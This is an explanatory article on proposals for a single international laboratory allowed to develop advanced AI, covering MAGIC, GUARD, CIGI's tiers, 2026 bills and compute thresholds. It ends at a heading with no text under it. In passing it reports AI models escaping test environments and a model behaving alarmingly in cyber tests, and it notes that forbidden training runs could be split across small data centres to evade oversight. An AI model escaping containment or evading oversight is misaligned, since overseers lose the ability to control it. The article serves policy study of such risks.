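# A single international laboratory as the only permitted route to advanced AI

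## What the proposal says and where it came from

An exclusive international laboratory is the only body allowed to develop artificial intelligence (AI) above an agreed limit, and several states run it together. The member states would ban everyone else, including companies and national governments, from such work, and each would enforce the ban on its own territory. Below the limit, firms could still build and sell "tool AI", meaning systems limited in scope or autonomy, such as a program that reads medical scans or predicts protein shapes. Many politicians have talked about shared AI research, and a few now want prohibitions, but they rarely call for both at once.

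Supporters of the idea fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control, and that companies or states racing one another will not stop in time. The idea has a precedent in a 1946 American plan to put dangerous atomic work under one international authority.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the paper that named the exclusive laboratory and proposed a design for it, acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition. They cite one common version, under which a system is AGI if it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. This is a test of paid labour more than of intellect.

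Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people use "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, which causes trouble in law because a ban on superintelligence alone would leave companies free to build AGI.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train one by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly making small adjustments to a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, so that its predictions improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, so a laboratory with a monopoly would have to guard the files that contain them as closely as any physical material. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and it is the usual measure for legal limits.

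### Why a state can regulate a training run

A law against training powerful AI would be useless if anyone could break it in secret. For now, training a frontier model in secret is very hard because it takes so much computing power. One of the American bills discussed below sets a limit of 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A single H100 would need more than three hundred years to reach the limit. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, and chips run well below full speed in real training. A developer therefore needs a large data centre and enough electricity to run it. The chips also depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML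 is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce those.

Hausenloy and colleagues base their enforcement scheme on this concentration. They argue that compute is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because it is physical and easy to detect, and because every kind of AI needs it. Member states would order cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to refuse any run above the limit. Later, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries outside the treaty. They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. That estimate dates from 2023, and investment in AI and the size of frontier models have both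 grown a great deal since.

A fixed limit on computing operations also becomes less effective each year, because chips get faster and cheaper and better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the limit from an initial 10^24 operations as methods improve. Each reduction would bring smaller projects and more people under the ban.

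### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2023 with a Financial Times essay about the race to build "God-like" AI. He imagined an "island", a highly secure and sealed-off facility where experts would do all work on such systems. Building them anywhere else would be illegal, and no system could leave the island for commercial use until its makers had shown it to be safe. A few months later he became chair of the British government's taskforce on AI models.

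In October 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues proposed making the island a treaty organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). They explicitly did not address whether a worldwide moratorium was politically feasible or which laws would enforce it, and they presented the consortium as one positive vision of the future.

Andrea Miotti, one of the three MAGIC authors, founded and leads ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit. In October 2024 it published a longer plan, "A Narrow Path". The plan's first aim was to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, would then keep the situation stable, and work on transformative AI under human control would follow.

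The most recent design is American-led. *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, collects papers and notes from work done the year before. In the central paper, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought cautioned that most of the series came from a line of research it did not plan to pursue further.

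Miotti, too, has changed his emphasis. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), he called for a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, through bilateral agreements, deterrence and Western leverage over chips. He said this did not mean a global regulator, and he did not ask for a joint laboratory. Of the two parts of the 2023 proposal, he was taking the prohibition to legislators.

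### The political situation in late 2026

Competing private companies build frontier AI. Most of the leading ones are in the United States, and other governments have little influence over them. Leicht (2026) recounts in *The Moonshot* that in June 2026 the American government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity, and paid hardly any attention to the effect on allies. The episode gives other countries a strong reason to want a share in a shared laboratory, but it also shows how little they could do to make Washington agree to one.

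Legislators in two countries have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities concerned. It would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into making such a system, and promote an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

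The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the two chambers of Congress on 23 and 24 September, goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system at or above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

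Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Its chances may have improved since then. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. However, President Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and a veto would be the obvious next obstacle.

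Neither bill would set up a laboratory, and the American one might hinder the creation of one. If its permanent ban made no exception for an international body, the United States could join a laboratory that stopped short of superintelligence but could not host one that built it.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety measures with no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. On 30 November OpenAI went somewhat further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. OpenAI had paused training of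 its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Its post did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted. OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed in the market, which is nearly the opposite of giving one laboratory a monopoly.

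Scientists have asked for an international body that would oversee AI laboratories rather than build AI itself. On 13 October 2026 about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for it after several incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. The body would set standards for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. The letter has no legal force, and one signatory, Toby Walsh, told Australian radio and television that countries could cooperate on reporting without sharing one regulatory system, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign; he attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

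Burnham has gone further in public than any other head of government. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. These would apply to anyone building frontier AI, but they don't specify who may build it. Even this milder plan has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which follows reporting by Politico.

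News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no endorsement of an exclusive laboratory by any government or large international organisation, though a ministry paper could have gone unreported. The nearest idea in that coverage is a "technology stability board" to assess models, which Canada's AI minister discussed with his G7 counterparts in September. Official enthusiasm for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics centre, is not an endorsement of an exclusive laboratory either, because the phrase has no single meaning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted the overlapping and competing descriptions of it into five concepts.

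### Five questions

A treaty based on the proposal would have to specify which systems only the laboratory may build and which tools stay open to all. The drafts of 2026 use different criteria. The American pause relies on training compute, the British bill on what a system could do to the state, and OpenAI on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

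The proposals also differ on who decides. MAGIC would be open to all nations, whereas MacAskill's project would leave most decisions to the United States, on the theory that the US would accept nothing less and that sharing fewer decisions would limit bureaucracy.

A country that gives up its own frontier AI will want something in return. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing scientific results and profits among the signatories. MacAskill would also share the benefits with countries outside the project.

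The laboratory would also have to protect the most valuable files in the world from thieves, its own staff and perhaps its own members, while still doing good research. The MAGIC paper grants that a diversity of groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised facility.

The last question is who would guard against the laboratory itself. OpenAI defends competition partly as a way to keep power from concentrating in a single organisation, and an exclusive laboratory would concentrate it by design. A note in Forethought's series suggests that if AI progress accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for one.

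## How an exclusive laboratory differs from other international AI projects

A laboratory is exclusive because developing advanced AI is banned everywhere else, and the ban has to bind the member governments and their armed forces as well as private companies. A laboratory with the best researchers and the largest computers in the world would still not be exclusive if a company could legally try to overtake it.

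Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC with CERN, which controls access to the world's largest particle collider, and with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that thirty-five nations are building in France. Those facilities are unique because they cost too much to duplicate, and no treaty stops a country from building a larger collider. MAGIC's members would have to outlaw copies of it, which is a far greater commitment than CERN requires.

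An international AI project may or may not ban others from building advanced AI, regardless of who can join it or what it is for. It could admit every country, a group of allies, or only the United States and China. Its purpose could be to reach AGI quickly, to find safer designs before adding capability, or to do open science. These features can be combined in any way. For example, a group of allies could ban all outside projects and rush to build AGI, while a body open to every country could run an academic institute and ban nothing. Two ministers who both support "an international AI laboratory" may therefore have very different projects in mind.

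David Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) offers a way to sort proposals by exclusivity alone, according to whether many, one or no organisations may legally work towards superintelligence. An exclusive laboratory falls under "one". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt led by the United States and China, falls under "none".

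### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC four properties: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

MAGIC's exclusivity would rest on two limits on training compute. Developers who crossed the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would have to report their training runs and accept closer monitoring and regular audits from their own government. The law would prohibit runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default, and only MAGIC could conduct them. National governments would therefore still regulate AI development below the higher threshold.

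For security, MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, vet its staff and divide the work so that few people saw all of it. The MAGIC proposal calls for a neutral host country and suggests Singapore, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

The United States and China might lead the project with an initial coalition, but they would have to commit early to letting every other country join. Countries that signed the treaty would accept the ban and receive a share of the benefits. A much smaller group of people would work on the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose them for their expertise, after security checks, and would make the group as nationally diverse as possible. A country could therefore be a full member of the treaty without having anyone in the laboratory.

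The safety focus determines the order of work. MAGIC would start by experimenting with models as large as the biggest at the time, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Its researchers would alter the designs so that people could follow how a model reaches its answers and set bounds on what it can do. They would first try to match existing capability in a form they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly extend it, and if they failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

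Nobody has such a proof for any large model, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they suggest. One candidate is "cognitive emulation", which would imitate human-like reasoning so that a system's limits were predictable. They also concede that such designs cannot compete with today's opaque models once developers give those models more computing power. This is the main reason the laboratory needs a ban on advanced AI development elsewhere, since a developer that intends to go slowly, and perhaps to stop, would lose an open race. The stopping rule could also apply from the first day, and if no design passed, MAGIC would in effect be a moratorium under which its staff continued research.

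MAGIC's first task would already involve training runs forbidden to everyone else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the initial limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Their moratorium covers training runs, so companies could presumably have kept selling models they had already trained while MAGIC spent years trying to reproduce the same abilities safely.

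The MAGIC paper also contains a second sequence that is hard to reconcile with the first. In its discussion of benefits, the paper describes MAGIC starting with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as extensions of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, or tools for finding cancer treatments. General-purpose systems come later, if the narrow ones prove safe enough. But the ban still allows companies to build narrow systems, so a government weighing membership might reasonably ask why it needs MAGIC for the early benefits.

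Hausenloy and colleagues support the design with three partial precedents, none of which combined a worldwide ban with a shared developer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but did not give one body the right to keep making them. The Manhattan Project kept a secret among about 130,000 people, but it belonged to one country's army. The TRIPS agreement on intellectual property concerns access to medicines that richer countries have developed.

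### GUARD

GUARD, a joint project on keeping advanced AI under human control, belongs to the second of three phases in ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*. Phase 0, "Safety", would introduce national laws that include a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. Phase 1, "Stability", would create GUARD and other international bodies so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not cause the restrictions to collapse. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design.

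ControlAI's proposed twenty-year ban would stop "anyone" from building superintelligence, which on a plain reading includes GUARD. GUARD's monopoly would then cover only systems more capable than those companies may build but short of superintelligence. By contrast, MAGIC could continue to any level of capability, as long as each step proved safe.

Companies would work under licence in the meantime. The main Phase 0 rules Wood lists would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed, require developers to have a valid safety justification before deploying a system, and create separate licences for training, computing power and applications. The two prohibitions concern what a system can do, so they would apply to small models as well as large ones.

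An online commenter on the plan suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions as companies do, which might win over the industry and make the laboratory more productive. It would also change the laboratory's purpose, because shareholders would want GUARD to release systems sooner, and the plan is meant to remove that pressure.

### CIGI's four tiers

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has described more exactly which systems would be reserved for a joint laboratory. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty with a separate safety protocol, which would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the global public.

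1. Systems of negligible risk would need no common rules, and each country could regulate them or not.
2. Systems of manageable risk would need a licence under shared standards. These might include outside safety evaluations and protection of the model weights against determined hackers.
3. Systems of tolerable risk could exist only in an international joint laboratory.
4. Systems of unacceptable risk would be illegal everywhere, including in the laboratory, until better safeguards brought the risk down.

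Cass-Beggs and colleagues justify the third tier by arguing that companies or countries racing to build such systems would cut corners on safety. Unlike MAGIC's, their restriction covers running a tier-three system as well as developing it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine member states eventually deploying the consortium's systems in their own economies, whereas CIGI's laboratory would keep its systems in-house and use them for shared global priorities.

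The laboratory could build such a system only if a monitoring agency recommended it, a political council authorised it, and the potential global benefits justified the risk. A scientific commission would assess how dangerous each type of system was, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

The size of the monopoly would depend on the state of the science, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe two opposite scenarios. If capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, few or no systems would be reserved for the joint laboratory, and national regulators would handle nearly everything. If capabilities advance fast and nobody knows how to control the resulting systems, many of the most advanced ones would be reserved for the laboratory, and even it would not train the most powerful systems it could.

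Deciding which tier a system belongs to is difficult. Nuclear regulators typically require that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core stay below one in 10,000 per year, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that politicians could debate AI risk in similar terms. Engineers can estimate that chance for a reactor, but the CIGI paper acknowledges that the methods for AI systems are in their infancy. Where scientists disagree, the paper proposes regulating on the most cautious reasonable estimate, so uncertainty would move systems into higher tiers and expand both the laboratory's monopoly and the outright ban.

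### International laboratories without a ban

Most plans for shared AI research do not restrict anyone. People often loosely call them a "CERN for AI". After reviewing CERN's history, RAND identified five concepts behind the label, each covering a different dimension of what earlier writers had described.

RAND proposes comparing the five concepts using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that assesses how much pressure a business faces from existing rivals, new entrants, substitute products, suppliers and customers. The comparison is meant to show which concept would deliver the most value and what would make each one hard to build. The tool also helps to show what a ban would change. A non-exclusive laboratory would face all five pressures, including rivals with far more money. An exclusive one would have no lawful rivals or new entrants, and its member states would have no other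 supplier. The few companies that make advanced chips would still have power over it.

MAGIC would also be less open than CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a method that lets a smaller model match a larger one could also make the largest models much more powerful.

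Academic proposals for an international AI laboratory predate the current alarm about AGI. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with a laboratory at an established academic institution. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on safety. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that AI is too young to regulate and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks. He sees the laboratory as an alternative to restrictions.

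Other proposals for international AI projects would add a competitor to the race that an exclusive laboratory is meant to end. Public AI (2025) presents a plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory for countries such as Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union. It would work at the frontier on open infrastructure, as a third choice alongside the American companies and China's state-backed industry. Uppsala University (2026) has published a case for a multinational partnership, based partly on safety. European governments badly want access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July, but access would not let them shape a model while it is in training. These are reasonable aims for countries without a frontier developer.

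In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China end their rivalry by jointly backing the best AI laboratory in the world. Their central idea does not require banning other laboratories, because the joint laboratory could be the best without being the only one.

Belfield describes a project that could gradually become exclusive. The United States, its allies and private companies would agree on a pilot, run it, and increase investment if it went well. They would then merge the remaining projects into it and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Two other institutions would support the partnership. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. The cost of training would also keep some competitors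 out. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, after total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is a later, similar proposal for an American-led project.

| Project | Does it bar everyone else? | Who may join | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, above a limit on training compute | Every country may sign; few people enter the laboratory | Safer designs first, then more capability |
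| GUARD | Yes, but nobody may build superintelligence for twenty years | States in an international system that grows out of national laws | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
| CIGI's joint laboratory | Yes, for tier three only | A core group first, eventually every country | Safety research and shared global benefits |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Not at first; it would later fold in other projects | The United States, its allies and companies | Secure and legitimate frontier AI |
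| AI Safety Project | No | Leading researchers and engineers | Safety research |
| Multilateral AI Research Institute | No | Academic researchers from several countries | Open science |
| Airbus for AI | No | Middle powers and private partners | A competitive frontier developer |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Not necessarily | The United States and China | Cooperation in place of a race |

### A monopoly that leaves out China

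If the United States and its allies banned private and national projects at home and allowed only a joint laboratory to exceed the limit, but left China out, the laboratory would be exclusive only within the coalition. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so Chinese companies could go on training larger models under Chinese law. A race among several companies would become a race between two blocs. Wood therefore insists that any agreement must include both the United States and China.

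The coalition could not make its laboratory exclusive by law, but it could try to do so by controlling the supply of chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. A coalition that included the chip companies could refuse to sell to outsiders, which would make its laboratory exclusive in practice until China could make enough comparable chips itself. The refusal would give China a strong reason to do so.

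MAGIC might well begin with only some states as members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries to come before any treaty, with export controls against states that stay out. Their plan differs from a permanent bloc because it promises early on to admit everyone. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries at the end, after the allies have consolidated their own projects. By then China would face a single, stronger rival, and it could respond by negotiating or by building a single project of its own. Until there is an agreement with China, "coalition monopoly" describes either version more accurately than "exclusive laboratory".

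### One laboratory on several sites

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC need not be a single building. Citing Yoshua Bengio, they describe a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and concede that it would be harder to secure and control. Such a network could still be exclusive if one organisation held the only legal permission to do the work and a single authority could stop it at every site.

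MAGIC's central rule halts work when nobody can prove the next step safe. If each site in a network judged its own proofs, the site with the loosest standard would move fastest and publish the most impressive results. The others would feel pressure to follow, creating a smaller version of the race that members had outlawed outside the network. A stricter arrangement would let each site choose its research but require one council to approve every large training run.

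The sites might also train one model together through distributed training, which spreads a run over several data centres. Uppsala University sees this as a way to pool Europe's computing power. It would not add to that power, though, and Europe has about a tenth as much as the United States. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. Advances in distributed training would also help lawbreakers divide a forbidden run among data centres too small to attract attention. Belfield counts such advances among the developments that would weaken his own proposals.

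A network also lets members relabel facilities they already have. If the American site were an existing company's data centre, with the company's own staff and its own copy of the weights, calling it international would change very little. The international body would need to control the weights at every site and be able to close a site even if the host government objected.

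## Where the line would run between permitted tools and reserved systems

The treaty creating an exclusive laboratory must define the work that everyone else gives up. The American atomic plan of 1946 similarly separated dangerous activities from safe ones. The AI proposals use three kinds of test: how much computation went into a system, what the system can do, and what kind of system it is, for instance whether it acts on its own. Most of the proposals start with the compute test, which inspectors can apply while a training run is still under way.

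### Counting operations

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 operations for MAGIC's ban on outside training, but give no figure for the lower "Frontier Threshold". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turns the idea into a draft treaty and gives both numbers. Developers could train systems freely below 10^21 operations. Between 10^21 and 10^24, they would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. Above 10^24, the treaty would ban both civilian and military systems.

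ControlAI, the organisation Miotti leads, has since proposed national regulators that would use a higher figure for a different purpose. Under its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, developers would need a licence at 10^25 operations, and outright prohibitions would depend on what a system can do.

| Proposal | Oversight begins | Prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | "Frontier Threshold", no figure | 10^24 |
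| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| ControlAI's national regulator | 10^25 (licence) | No compute figure; a list of banned abilities |
| American bill of September 2026 | No separate figure | 10^25, until safety rules exist |

No one can show that danger begins at any of these figures. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations addressed to Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, defends 10^24 on several grounds. It was roughly the size of ChatGPT, most AI work needs far less, and some experts expected AGI within a few years. He also cites a 1998 extrapolation that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. These are reasons for caution, and they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. A limit that is too high lets someone build AGI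 outside the laboratory, while one that is too low holds up harmless work. (Miotti's text has these two errors the wrong way round.)

Miotti's treaty defines an operation as a calculation on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster. Read literally, his definition would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. A treaty would need a rule for converting between number formats before anyone could tell whether a run had broken it.

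### Finding a forbidden run

MAGIC's rule that cloud providers must refuse large runs would stop developers who rent their computers, but not companies that own their data centres. ControlAI would therefore require a licence for any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. A hundred H100s at full speed would need almost four months to reach 10^24 operations, so an inspector would have time to notice the run.

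The *International Agreement* sets a much lower limit, under which nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations, where the agreement's oversight begins, in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10^24, where its ban begins. A small group could therefore evade oversight fairly easily, but it would struggle to break the ban.

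Governments would first have to find the chips. They could combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need ongoing access to the buildings to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

Better chips could eventually handle some of the enforcement. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, argues for closing off AGI and superintelligence altogether and proposes several technical controls. A chip could stop working unless its permission was regularly renewed, or connect only to approved partners, and a developer could supply cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. Until tamper-resistant versions of these controls exist, enforcement depends on people visiting data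 centres.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

Better algorithms would loosen a limit of 10^24 operations every year, and published estimates of their progress give a rough idea of how fast.

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times MAGIC's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of f each year, a model with the same abilities could be trained within the limit after log(500)/log(f) years.

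Estimates of the factor differ a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a little under a threefold reduction each year. The 95 per cent interval runs from five to fourteen months, which would put the wait between about four years and more than ten. The study looks mainly at pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and so misses gains from later refinement.

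Aaron Scher, who helped draft the *International Agreement*, included that refinement in an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. He followed the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute, and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so any error in outside estimates carries over into his rate.

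| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis for the rate | Time until the 5 × 10^26 model's abilities fit under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate, rounded | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | Slightly beyond the fast end of their interval | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | Scher, low end | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | Scher, high end | 1.5 years |

If the ability that worries governments needs ten times as much compute, the wait grows by about two years at the slowest rate and by seven months at the fastest. Raising the limit to 10^25, the figure in the American bill, shortens the wait by the same amounts.

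A ban might slow the erosion. All these rates come from a period when companies spent heavily on experiments, published many of their methods and could train small models on the output of large ones. An effective treaty would reduce all three, but nobody has measured how much of the progress depends on them.

A measure of training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. Miotti acknowledges this in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls compute the best proxy available, but notes that OpenAI had improved its results by letting a model work longer on each answer, and concludes that a policy can't rely on compute thresholds alone. *Keep the Future Human* would therefore limit the compute for running models as well as for training them.

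### Testing what a system can do

A capability test, unlike a compute threshold, does not become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because a system that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether it took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train.

The United States already has a version of this. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI systems' hacking ability. Developers may volunteer a model for assessment and give the government up to thirty days of access before release. Within weeks the government had used this arrangement to influence the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says this licensing is "voluntary" in name only.

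The think tank also quotes the government's definition of a frontier model: a general-purpose model whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A treaty would have to specify which date "today" refers to. If it is the date of the definition, the category grows as ordinary products catch up. If it is the date of each assessment, the category always holds the few best models, and a model that was too dangerous for private hands in 2026 could become legal in 2028 only because a stronger one had appeared.

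Capability tests also come late, because a system can't be tested until it exists. A company might discover that it had broken the law only after it had built the forbidden system. For this reason, Hausenloy and colleagues reject after-the-fact auditing as the main safeguard. They compare AI with biological weapons, which governments control without waiting for someone to make them. Forecasting is of limited help because developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not which particular skills it will have.

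The tests are also incomplete. Miotti points out that nobody has a full list of dangerous scenarios or of the abilities that would matter in them, and that users keep finding new abilities long after release. ControlAI nevertheless wants "general intelligence benchmarks" to help decide which developers need regulating. It doesn't name any, and Miotti says in the interview that science has no way to measure intelligence. A test that finds no dangerous abilities therefore can't establish that a system is safe to leave with its owner, though one that does find them can still justify taking the system away.

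### Judging what kind of system it is

The proposals' promise that companies may keep "tools" depends on a third test, based on the system's properties. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) tells the American government that "tool" or "narrow" AI could serve cancer research, economic growth and national security without the abilities that make other systems dangerous.

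Aguirre draws the line more exactly, using three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning high capability. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but narrow and not very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable at one game and easy to control. These systems, each with one property, would remain open to everyone. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* would allow them under careful management but ban any system that combined all three.

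This matches what many people mean by a tool, but autonomy is much easier to add than the other properties. Making a weak model capable takes a great deal of training, whereas a programmer can make a capable, general model more autonomous by writing software that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions. A company could lawfully sell the passive model and leave customers to supply the software.

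*A Narrow Path* also bases its limits on systems' properties. It would ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, and "unbounded" AI. ControlAI calls a system unbounded if there is no robust argument that it won't use its dangerous abilities. A regulator could delete a system that broke these rules and prosecute its developer.

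The ban on AI improving AI is the hardest condition to apply. According to starship006 (2024), an online critic who considers at least two of the other conditions reasonable, the plan would forbid any AI from having "a major role" in improving AI. An assistant that corrects a programmer's typing errors or writes trivial functions would be allowed, but a language model that adjusts its own parameters would not. Most real work falls between these cases. The critic's example is a short program that tries out different training settings, which he would call trivial even though its purpose is to improve a model. Programmers also use assistants to draft code they could have written more slowly themselves, and it is unclear how much time an assistant must save before its role becomes major.

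Since he wrote, the middle ground has grown. The *International Agreement* notes that by late 2025 some large technology companies claimed that AI wrote a substantial share of their code, so a strict reading would affect the daily work of every AI company. Requiring a person to approve each improvement might not solve this. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a two-day workshop of twenty experts, observes that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. A tired engineer could formally approve a thousand changes a day without reviewing them properly.

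### Four hard cases

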